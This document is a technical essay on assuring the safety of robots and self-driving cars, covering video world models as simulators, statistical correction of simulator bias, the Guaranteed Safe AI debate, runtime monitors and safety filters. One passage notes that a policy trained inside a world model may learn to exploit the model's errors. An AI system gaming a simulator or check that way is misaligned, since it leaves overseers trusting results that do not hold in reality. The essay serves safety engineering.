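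The researchers also used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up, and built the same scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that soft toys would lower the success rate least and unfamiliar objects most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. With only four kinds of change, two unrelated sets of numbers would agree at least this well about one time in 14, so this is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The videos also showed one reason for the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead.

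For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes containing a hazard and paired them with ambiguous requests. They kept only scenes in which neither the picture nor the request alone was enough to recognise the danger. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot's gripper touched a person's hand. Another simulated robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot made the same mistakes. The tests therefore found real failures without endangering anyone, but they did not measure how often such failures occur or how many would not appear in Veo's simulations. Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo still has trouble simulating contact between objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper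 is handling another.

Other video models have the opposite bias. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two video models with a real robot and found that both made the tasks easier than they really were. The comparison used only five real trials per policy and task. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a video model's errors are conservative.

Some of the published agreement between predicted and real success rates also comes from easier tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 sessions. But its model received the actions the policy had taken in each session, and those actions contain clues about the outcome. If the gripper went back for a second attempt, for example, the first had probably missed. No such recordings exist for a new policy, so it has to respond to generated images, as in the Veo tests.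 Even then, a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that enters new situations (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026). According to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the strictest test is to train a policy inside the model and see whether it learns to exploit the model's errors.

A model can also predict the right number of failures for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to collect a cloth in a basket. In the reference run, the robot grasps the cloth and drops it. In the generated video, it tries to pick up the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but a developer who saw only the video would try to improve the robot's choice of target rather than its grip.

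Zhang and colleagues compared seven world models with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. In RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, they sorted failures into planning and execution errors. Each model's predictions of how often these types occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. All seven models, including the one that tracked overall success best, were also poor at showing how policies differ in the stage of a task at which they fail.

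The most worrying result for safety is that world models can underestimate how much a change in the surroundings hurts a policy. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped in the reference simulator, for example because a basket had moved. In 95.2% of cases in RoboTwin, the world models underestimated the drop. Suppose the cart never crashes on a dry floor but crashes on 60% of trips on a wet one. A model with this weakness might show crashes on 10% of wet trips, or none, and an assessor relying on it would set the limits of safe use too wide.

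A lack of failures in the training data may be part of the reason world models wrongly predict successful interactions. *ProWorld* (2026) adds failed interactions from a detailed simulator to make this error less likely. Its model also predicts the robot's joint positions and other internal readings, so the policy does not have to rely on generated images alone.

### Waymo's generated roads

Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in simulation. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and adapted to driving. Genie 3 learned from many varied videos, so the Waymo model can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. Waymo trained the model further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances.

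Engineers can control the simulation by describing the weather or time of day in words, rearranging the road, traffic lights and other vehicles, or changing how the Waymo car drives. For example, they can return to a recorded drive in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first. Older systems rebuild a scene from recorded sensor data and break down when the simulated car strays too far from its original route, because they have no data for the new viewpoint. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing parts. The resulting scene can look convincing, but it may leave out a hidden cyclist who was really there.

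The announcement describes the simulations as highly realistic and shows many examples, but gives no figures for their accuracy, such as how often the software behaves the same way in simulation as on the road, or how far the generated lidar readings differ from real ones. It also doesn't explain how Waymo would estimate the frequency of the rare events it simulates. A simulated encounter with an elephant can reveal a fault in the software, but to calculate a crash rate, Waymo would also need to know how often its cars meet elephants.

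### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

If a simulator's predictions are biased, an assessor can measure the bias in a small number of real trials and subtract it. Suppose a simulated cart stops within 10 cm of its mark on 95% of 10,000 trips. The assessor repeats 100 of these trips with the real cart. On those, the simulator predicted 94 good stops and the real cart made 90. The simulator overestimated the success rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 95 − 4, or 91%.

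The precision of this estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trips. If it is wrong on only four of the 100, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the 100 real trips alone. The assessor would have needed about 234 real trips to match that without the simulator. If the six simulated failures are statistically unrelated to the ten real ones, the margin grows to about 7.5 points, and she would get a more precise estimate from the real trips alone.

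Badithela and colleagues developed this idea for robots in their method, SureSim, which uses a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. The simple margins above are approximations that can be too narrow when there are few trials. SureSim calculates an interval that contains the true average with at least the stated probability, however few trials there are.

Badithela and colleagues took a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested whether it could do the same with about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. A successful grasp earned partial credit. With real tests of 60 objects, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding simulated tests of another 700 objects narrowed it to 0.16, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials otherwise needed for that width. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.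 For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they restricted that policy to three of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator did not help.

The guarantee requires the real and simulated objects to come from the same distribution, which was only roughly true in these experiments. Nobody has a collection of thousands of real objects with matching computer models, so Badithela and colleagues took the extra simulated objects from an existing library and removed kinds that had no counterpart among the real ones.

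*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in the real samples needed for self-driving cars, using a related technique called control variates and a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For estimates of how close the car comes to other road users at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples alone. The simulated and real results were almost perfectly correlated, which is easier when the simulator rebuilds the same drives. Badithela and colleagues point out that control variates lack SureSim's guarantee for small samples, because the method relies on a variance estimate that may be too low. In their tests, the method's intervals missed the true average more often as they added simulations.

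These savings apply to averages such as a success rate or a typical distance. For rare failures, the assessor must still use the 3/*n* formula. Suppose the cart's simulated collision rate is one in a million, and simulation and reality agree on all 100 paired trips. She can then be 95% confident only that they disagree on fewer than about 3% of trips, so the real collision rate could still be close to 3%. Unless she can assume something about the simulator's errors, she needs about three million real trips to lower that bound to one in a million, as many as she would need without a simulator.

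## Checking the model against the real world

Proofs depend on measurements of the real cart as much as simulators do. Suppose the cart crosses a wet road, where its brakes slow it at 3 m/s² instead of 5. The controller from the earlier proof lets a cart travelling at 10 m/s accelerate as long as the obstacle is at least 11.41 m away. If the cart accelerates at exactly that distance, a tenth of a second later it is travelling at 10.2 m/s with 10.40 m left. It then brakes, but it needs 17.34 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s. The proof contains no errors, but it assumes that the cart can brake at 5 m/s², which is false on this road.

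A simulator tuned on dry roads also misses the crash. The cart stops in time in every run, and after 3.0 million such runs an assessor could claim a collision rate below one in a million, but that would be true only of dry roads. Either model would have revealed the problem if an engineer had thought of rain and added wet roads to it.

To repair the proof, the engineer can allow any braking from 3 to 5 m/s² and use 3 in the invariant, which becomes *v*² ≤ 6*d*. If the brakes deliver *b*, the quantity 6*d* − *v*² changes at the rate 2*v*(*b* − 3). This rate is never negative when *b* is at least 3, so braking preserves the condition on both surfaces. But a cart moving at 10 m/s now needs 18.35 m of clear road before it may accelerate, almost seven metres more than before. On a dry road this adds less than a second to each stop. The delay is longer if the cart's sensors don't reach that far,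 because the cart must then travel more slowly. With a sensor range of 12 m, it can travel at 10 m/s if its brakes always deliver 5 m/s², but only at about 8 m/s if they may deliver as little as 3.

### How model errors weaken a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues use the formula (1 − *ε*)ⁿ to calculate how far a proof's guarantee falls after *n* steps with an error probability of *ε* per step. If *ε* = 0.0001, the guarantee falls to about 90.5% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. The remaining 9.5% is unaccounted for, so it makes practically no difference whether the proven failure rate was zero or one in a million. An engineer should therefore improve the model before strengthening the proof.

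*ε* would have to be about one in a billion to reduce the unexplained part to one in a million. By the 3/*n* formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion steps without an error. One cart would need nine and a half years of nonstop driving, and 50 carts would need about ten weeks. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about wet roads if it had not rained during those weeks.

The 9.5% is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower. Many errors are harmless, for example when the brakes work better than predicted or no obstacle is near. Errors also tend to cluster in the same trips. If one trip in 10,000 crosses a wet road and the model is wrong at every step of that trip, its average error rate is one step in 10,000, but only one trip in 10,000 is at risk. In the formula, *ε* is the chance of an error at a step if no earlier step had one. An engineer who knows only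 the average error rate should add the probabilities for all *n* steps instead, which gives *nε*, here 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to a simulator if *ε* is the most that the probability of any event at the next step can differ between the simulator and the real world, starting from the same state. With the numbers above, the probability of a collision could be one in a million in the simulator but as high as 9.5% in the real world.

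### Why a vaguer model can be more reliable

A model that predicts exact futures is almost always wrong. If it predicts that a cart braking from 10 m/s will slow to 9.5 m/s after a tenth of a second, a real speed of 9.51 m/s contradicts it. A model that instead predicts a speed between 9.5 and 9.7 m/s is right on both dry and wet roads. The engineer makes *ε* smaller by giving up precision, as in the airport example.

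The table shows the benefits and drawbacks for the engineer of assuming weaker brakes. Its figures are based on the assumptions that braking on dry roads follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and that one stop in 10,000 is on a wet road, where the brakes deliver between 3 and 4 m/s².

| Assumed minimum braking | Dry stops below it | All stops below it | Distance needed to accelerate at 10 m/s |
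|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50% | 50% | 11.41 m |
| 4.8 m/s² | 16% | 16% | 11.85 m |
| 4.4 m/s² | 0.13% | 0.14% | 12.83 m |
| 4 m/s² | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 14.02 m |
| 3 m/s² | practically none | practically none | 18.35 m |

An engineer with measurements only from dry roads would probably choose 4 m/s². Compared with 4.4 m/s², that choice requires 1.2 m of extra distance and seems to make errors thousands of times rarer. Because of the wet roads, it makes them only about 14 times rarer. A wider range reduces *ε* only if it covers the conditions that occur, and a curve fitted to dry stops contains no information about wet ones.

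When an engineer does not know a probability exactly, she can also give the model a range, an approach statisticians call imprecise probability. If each distance reading fails independently with a probability between 0.5% and 2%, the chance of three failures in a row is between about 0.1 and 8 in a million, and a sound claim has to use the higher figure.

### Can physical models be good enough?

Dickson doubts that anyone can build adequate models for the AI threats that matter most. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees about the world. The proof about the Perseverance rover's landing software, described earlier, would still have held if a defective transistor had stopped the computer during the descent. Dickson also points out that self-driving cars come with no proof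 that they won't crash, despite the money invested and the lives at risk.

He is right that a proof never covers the world. But the lander example is weaker than it looks, because the engineers set out to prove something about software. Their proof doesn't show whether a useful model of the descent, with limits on wind and thrust, would have been possible. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one commenter cited the ACAS X proofs as evidence that formal verification of physical systems is already mature. Another replied that those proofs cover only part of the problem and assume that the aircraft responds correctly and has no mechanical fault. Both descriptions are fair, because engineers can prove useful things about moving machines, but every such proof depends on assumptions that somebody has to check.

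In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. But moving the problem can be useful when the new questions are easier to answer. The cart's proof replaces "will it ever hit an obstacle?" with a few simpler questions, such as "do the brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s²?", which a mechanic can investigate in an empty yard. For a new virus, the replacement question might be whether a model of the human immune system leaves anything out, which is no easier to answer than the original.

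### Starting conditions

Even with perfect rules, a model needs data about the world's initial state, and Dickson argues that for most AI threats nobody can collect enough. His example is a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which took 1.4 petabytes to store. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes. Running the model would be difficult too. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, that covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

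*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that complete starting data are critical only for a model that predicts one exact future. Many safety claims require only that some quantity stay below a limit. The cart example supports this. If the sensor measures the distance to within 5 cm, the controller can subtract 5 cm from each reading and the proof still holds. Even a proof that the cart will stop before it reaches a pedestrian can use an upper limit on how fast people move instead of a map of the pedestrian's brain.

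The reply is less convincing when the harm depends on details that nobody can measure. A sound but vague model of the human body has to allow every reaction that a virus might cause, including death, so a check against it would reject even harmless viruses. Ranges can also grow until they are useless, as some of the reachability tools' enclosures did. Frequent measurements solve this for the cart, but not for an action with delayed, irreversible effects.

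Dalrymple and colleagues add that the objection applies to every safety strategy, because each relies on beliefs about the world that might be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it does not show that all strategies need equally strong assumptions. An assessor who relies on three million real trips assumes that future trips will resemble them, while one who relies on a proof needs far fewer trips but has to trust the equations, the limits and the sensor.

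### A robot that plays table tennis

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as its main example of a good physical abstraction. According to the paper, the robot trained entirely in a simulation fitted to real data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

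The example shows that an engineer can sometimes replace complicated physics with a simple model. But it is better evidence for approximate simulators than for proofs because, as the defence acknowledges, the springs have no certified limit on their error. A player can misjudge one ball in ten and still win the match, but the same error rate in a cart's stops would wreck it within a day. The defence suggests adding a monitor that compares the real ball with the model and switches to a backup controller if they diverge. This would make the robot more robust, but only if the monitor detected the error while there was still time to reach the ball.

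### Bridges and ships

Omohundro answers Dickson's doubts about long-lasting guarantees by pointing to the world's five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries. Bridge engineers have equations, tables of material properties and design rules, and they know the conditions under which their models are valid. Omohundro proposes writing the design rules in a formal language so that a computer can check whether a design follows them. Bridge failure rates support him. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

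This is strong evidence that physical models can remain reliable for a long time, but theory is only part of the reason. Another participant in the discussion observed that engineers greatly overbuild most things to suppress effects they cannot model well, which is a physical version of assuming weak brakes. A bridge can carry a lot of spare steel and still be useful, and it stays in one place, where inspectors can watch it age. An agent that moves through changing surroundings has neither advantage.

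Omohundro also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed after a container ship lost power and struck one of its piers, killing six people. He asked how much a design with guaranteed protection against such an accident would be worth. A commenter wondered how anyone could prove that a ship would keep its power. The commenter argued that the proof would be impossible in a model built from basic physics and trivial in a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and saw no obviously correct level of detail in between. Another commenter said that even after engineers finish a safe design, managers must approve it without removing essential features, shipwrights must build it as drawn, and the crew must follow the maintenance manual.

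Omohundro replied that engineers cannot prevent all physical failures but can put accurate limits on their probability and the damage they do. He also wants records of parts and repairs that anyone can verify. This is reasonable, but a limit on the probability of a blackout has to come largely from experience with generators that failed. If that experience lacks data on a new type of generator, or on blackouts that a crew did not report, the proof would have the same gaps.

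### Does fundamental physics help?

Omohundro argues that physics does have a complete set of rules, at least for everyday conditions. He relies on *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021), which discusses the "Core Theory", a combination of the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity. Carroll argues that such theories, called effective field theories, specify the energies and interaction strengths at which they apply, and that once experiments have confirmed a theory within that domain, physicists can be confident that it will remain accurate there. Omohundro puts the Core Theory's limit at about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten.

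The participant who had mentioned overbuilding doubted that this helps engineers. The approximations engineers use are local, and differ between optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors. Often nobody derives them from a deeper theory, and engineers measure what happens instead. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure.

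A physicist in the discussion replied that the simplifications do lose accuracy, but scientists know what they leave out at each step and why, and can do a more careful calculation if they have doubts. For example, nobody includes the gravity between molecules when calculating water's freezing point, because it is far too weak to matter. He also said that a standard method for calculating the band gap, a property of semiconductors, for decades gave values that were too low. Everyone in the field knew this, which he took as a sign that researchers were not quietly adjusting their calculations to match experiments. But he said he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

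The two were largely answering different questions. The Core Theory gives excellent reasons to believe that no unknown force will act on the cart. It does not supply the braking figure, because nobody can calculate the grip of a worn tyre on a wet road from particle physics. Engineers instead use a friction formula in which the braking deceleration equals a coefficient times the acceleration of gravity. The coefficient is about 0.5 on the dry road and 0.3 on the wet one. The formula does not show where 0.5 stops being valid, which is the feature Carroll values in effective field theories, so engineers have to find that boundary by testing.

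Dalrymple and colleagues would use fundamental physics more directly. A specification could require the system to stay within the domain where the theory is known to be accurate. The cart's engineers can apply the same idea more modestly, for example by forbidding the cart to drive on any surface where nobody has tested the brakes.

### Conformance testing

In conformance testing, engineers give the real system and the model the same commands from the same starting state and compare the results. If the model allows a range of behaviour, they check whether the real behaviour falls within it. If the model assumes that the cart always brakes at 3 m/s² or more, a single stop at 2.8 m/s² proves the assumption wrong. If 3,000 stops drawn at random from the cart's working conditions all reach 3 m/s² or more, engineers can use the 3/*n* formula to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one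 stop in 1,000 falls short.

By that count, testing the brakes takes as many runs as testing for collisions, but it has several advantages. The cart can brake in an empty yard, so nobody risks an accident. Each stop also produces a measurement. A weakest stop of 3.1 m/s² shows that the assumption has little margin, which a trip without a collision would not show. Engineers can concentrate on the worst conditions, such as worn brake pads and a full load on a wet slope, if they have good reason to believe that all other conditions are easier. The results also remain useful when somebody replaces the planner, since the brakes do not depend on it.

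A simulator that predicts one exact stopping point will always be slightly wrong, so engineers first have to choose a tolerance, such as 10 cm. They should check individual stops as well as the average error, because a simulator that places the cart 20 cm too far forward on smooth roads and 20 cm too far back on rough ones could have an average error near zero. Some of the test commands should come from a planner that has searched for good plans in that simulator, because the earlier experiments on model exploitation showed that the simulator's predictions are most likely to be wrong for these commands.

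A successful test of one cart does not show that the next cart is the same. Dickson raises this problem for a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a safety proof. The buyer cannot easily tell whether the circuits match those in the proof, or whether someone has added a back door. He concludes that such proofs would need intensive, continuous physical inspection. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, together with verifiable records of where each part came from. These measures could stop a supplier from swapping a part, but they would not reveal that a genuine brake pad had worn thin, so someone still has to test each cart's brakes regularly.

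### Uncertainty estimates

Conformance tests take place before the cart is deployed, but the road may change afterwards. An agent can respond to such changes if its model includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. In theory, Bayesian induction solves this by assigning probabilities to many possible world models and updating those probabilities as data arrive.

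Suppose the cart considers two models, a dry road with braking of 5 m/s² and a wet road with braking of 3 m/s², and initially gives the wet road a 1% probability. It taps its brakes and measures 3.2 m/s², with a standard error of 0.5. This measurement is about 600 times as likely on the wet road, so the probability of a wet road rises to 86%. The cart should still plan for the weaker braking, despite the remaining 14% probability of a dry road. If the claim is a collision rate below one in a million, the cart has to plan for the wet road long before a wet road becomes more likely than a dry one.

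The calculation can still go badly wrong if the true model is not among the candidates. On ice the cart might measure 1 m/s². That is four standard errors from the wet-road prediction and eight from the dry-road one, so the cart becomes practically certain that the road is merely wet. To catch such errors, it should also check whether its best model explains the data. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to consider far more models than any engineer could list, by training neural networks to propose theories or by running many candidate programs and keeping those that fit the data. Exact calculation is usually impossible, but these approximations improve with more computation. These methods cannot distinguish between theories that agree on all the data so far, such as two friction models that differ only on ice.

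Engineers can also build a range from a simulator's past errors. If they record the error in the predicted stopping distance on 999 stops, the chance that the next error exceeds all of them is at most one in 1,000. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which can make almost any predictor give ranges with a known error rate. Engineers don't need to know how the simulator works, but the next stop has to come from the same mixture of conditions as the recorded ones. If they recorded stops only on dry roads, the one-in-1,000 limit may not hold on wet ones.

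### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks whether observations still agree with the model while the system is operating. For the cart that brakes at between 3 and 5 m/s², the monitor can compare two consecutive readings. If the cart braked for *t* seconds between them and is still moving, its speed should have fallen by between 3*t* and 5*t* m/s, and the distance should have shrunk by its average speed times *t*. Any other result means the cart has done something the model does not allow.

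Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method derives monitors like this from the hybrid program used in the safety proof, and proves that any observed change that passes the check is one the program permits. The safety theorem covers every permitted run, so if the readings are accurate and every check has passed, the real cart has kept to *v*² ≤ 6*d* and has not hit anything. ModelPlex can produce a similar check for the controller, which tests each command before the cart carries it out, for example by rejecting acceleration when *G* does not hold.

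A monitor's alarm can come too late. In the earlier example, the cart's model assumes brakes of exactly 5 m/s², but the road is wet. The cart starts braking at 10.2 m/s, and the model predicts a speed of 9.7 m/s a tenth of a second later. The actual speed is 9.9 m/s, so the monitor reacts at the first opportunity. By then the obstacle is 9.4 m away and the cart needs 16.3 m to stop. No backup controller can prevent this collision, because the wrong model had already been used to set how close the cart could get before braking.

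The cart can check for the error earlier by braking briefly while the obstacle is still 30 m away. Sensor noise limits how short this test can be. If each speed reading is accurate to within 0.05 m/s, a 0.1 s test measures the braking only to within 1 m/s², so a result of 4 m/s² could come from either road. A 0.5 s test measures it to within 0.2 m/s². But the test covers only the surface beneath the cart, and there might be a puddle just in front of the obstacle, so the cart still needs a cautious assumption about the road ahead.

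Noise also causes false alarms. At ten checks a second, a monitor that is wrong once in 10,000 checks stops the cart for no reason about every 17 minutes. Engineers can increase the monitor's tolerance, but then the proof has to cover the additional errors that the monitor lets through.

A monitor that compares only consecutive readings cannot detect some errors. If a misaligned sensor always reports the obstacle as five metres farther away than it is, the reported distance shrinks at the right rate and every check passes until the crash. A second sensor of a different type could reveal the offset.

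A monitor for a learned simulator similarly compares the predicted camera image or latent state with the next real one and raises an alarm when the difference is unusually large. Engineers usually set the threshold from recorded data because there is no proof that a small prediction error implies safety. For example, a wet road might differ from a dry one by only a few faint reflections in the image, too little to trigger the alarm, even though the stopping distance is two thirds longer.

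## Letting the agent plan in a simulator and checking each action against a proof

A planner can safely use an unverified simulator if a separate component, called a safety filter, checks each action before the cart carries it out. The simulator can include camera images, loose boxes and people, and the planner uses it to find the action that gets the load to its bay soonest. The filter uses a formal model of only distance, speed and acceleration, and blocks any action it can't show to be safe. If the simulator is wrong about the brakes, the planner will propose bad actions, but they won't cause a collision as long as the formal model is right.

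*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the planner was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the ground, but not of the pilot.

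Engineers can therefore replace the planner without a new proof, but Hobbs and colleagues think they still need some confidence in the controller that the filter guards. For example, a planner that looks for the shortest trip will push the cart to the filter's limit on every approach, so a small error in the formal model could cause a collision that a cautious driver would never come close to.

### One decision, step by step

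Suppose the cart is 13 m from the obstacle, travelling at 10 m/s, and the best rollout begins by accelerating at 2 m/s². The filter evaluates the proved condition *G* using the distance, the speed and the proposed acceleration. At this speed *G* requires 11.41 m, so the action passes.

A tenth of a second later, the cart is moving at 10.2 m/s with 11.99 m left, and the planner proposes accelerating again. *G* requires 11.85 m, so the action passes with 14 cm to spare. At the next decision the speed is 10.4 m/s and the distance is 10.96 m, but *G* requires 12.29 m, so the filter discards the proposal and brakes. The cart needs 10.82 m to stop, so full braking would stop it 14 cm from the obstacle. Once the cart has slowed to about 0.9 m/s, *G* permits acceleration again, and the planner can move it closer.

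The planner may have made 45,000 predictions to choose each action. The filter needs only a few multiplications and a comparison.

The cart's filter relies on the invariant from the earlier proof, *v*² ≤ 2*Bd*, which describes the set of states from which the cart can still stop in time. For more complicated systems, engineers have several ways to find such a set.

### Shields from temporal logic

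*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) generates a filter, called a shield, from a temporal-logic specification and a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. A program treats the specification and model as a game in which, on each turn, the environment produces any observation the model allows and the agent then chooses an action. The program finds every state from which the agent can avoid ever breaking the specification, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

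One example is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the program produced the shield in less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The program derived this rule from the specification and the model, so nobody had to write it by hand.

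A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action afterwards. With a list, a planner can leave blocked actions out of its rollouts. Replacement also works with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. But an agent that trains with replacement may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

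Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields in several small simulations. In one, a car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The shield took two seconds to compute. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance. In a grid world, a shielded agent found the best route when it offered three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for blocked ones. Agents that offered only one action, or received penalties, settled on worse routes.

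### Learning within proved limits

To build this kind of shield, engineers must divide distance and speed into a finite number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) instead uses a proof about a hybrid program, like the one for the cart. It applies the two ModelPlex checks described earlier, one to the last observed movement and one to each proposed action. As long as the movement fits the model, the agent learns by trial and reward but may choose only actions that pass the second check.

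They tested this on a simulated car that has to follow another without hitting or losing it. They trained one agent with the filter and one without, and then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Result | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 10,492 |
| Loses the car in front | 12,375 | 2,284 |
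| Follows steadily | 473 | 72 |

The filter prevented every crash, but the filtered agent lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. (The paper's text states that the filtered agent fell behind less often, but its own figures contradict this.) The filter alone did not cause the agent to fall behind, because it permitted steady following. The simple learning algorithm rarely found that behavior, with or without the filter. The unfiltered agent crashed from 82% of the starting states, so it is a weak baseline. The experiment supports the claim that a filter can make a poor agent safe, but it provides little evidence about how much a filter would reduce a good agent's performance.

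### Control barrier functions

The filter for the cart either accepts an action or brakes fully, which makes for a rough ride. A control barrier function lets the filter intervene gradually. For the cart, engineers can use

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*B*

which is the distance that would remain in front of the cart after full braking. The filter keeps *h* from falling too fast:

*dh*/*dt* ≥ −α*h*

The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If α is 2 per second and the cart is moving at 10 m/s, the condition becomes *a* ≤ *h* − 5. At 17 m from the obstacle, *h* is 7, so the cart may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At 15 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 12.5 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake fully.

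*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) explains how this works for machines with many motors. At each step, a computer finds the command closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the inequality. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can often solve quickly. In one simulation, a two-legged robot uses such a filter to walk across stepping stones, and would fall if it missed a stone by a few centimetres.

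Before using the filter, engineers have to prove that some available command satisfies the inequality in every state where *h* is zero or more. The earlier proof showed that full braking always does so for the cart. Engineers also have to choose α. The smaller α is, the earlier and more gently the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar setting to an older type of industrial filter that usually intervened only at the edge of the safe set.

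### The simplex design

Black-box simplex, described earlier, is a version of the older simplex design, which also pairs an unverified controller with a trusted backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A decision module switches to the backup before the system leaves the set of recoverable states. Engineers often build in a margin equal to the farthest the state could move in one time step. *G* gives this margin exactly for the cart, with full braking as the backup.

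In the original design, engineers must prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is difficult if the backup is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with the runtime checks described earlier. If a check fails or takes too long, the system follows the last sequence of backup commands that passed. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

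The backup also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over. After one bad proposal, the cart's planner would not regain control for the rest of the day. Their design returns control to the neural network and retrains it to make fewer unsafe proposals. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also switches back once the system is safe and stable.

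The table compares the work that each design requires.

| Design | Before operation | For each action |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from temporal logic | Build a finite model that allows everything the surroundings can do, and solve the game | Look up the permitted actions |
| Fulton and Platzer's method | Prove a safety theorem for a hybrid program | Evaluate two arithmetic conditions |
| Control barrier function | Prove that a suitable command exists in every safe state | Solve a small optimisation problem |
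| Simplex | Prove that the backup can recover from a known set of states | Check that the next state is in the set |
| Black-box simplex | Prove that the checking procedure is sound | Check the backup's commands from the next state |

Black-box simplex needs the least proof in advance but often the most computation during operation. If engineers describe the recoverable states too narrowly at design time, the backup takes over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this description as the main constraint on a good switching rule.

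### When the formal model turns out to be wrong

If the monitor detects something that the formal model does not allow, the filter's guarantee no longer applies. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, so the shield is not required to block anything afterwards. Fulton and Platzer deliberately let the agent try any action until the model fits again, because their proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the listed actions.

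They tested this by randomly moving the two simulated cars closer together, with a probability of 5%. The filtered agent crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on how long it had trained, while the unfiltered agent crashed from more than 10,000. A refined version also rewarded the agent for returning to states that the model describes. When the probability of disturbance was 50%, this version crashed from 34 starting states instead of 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can experiment freely in a simulator, but a real cart near people should normally stop when its model fails, unless its brakes are faulty.

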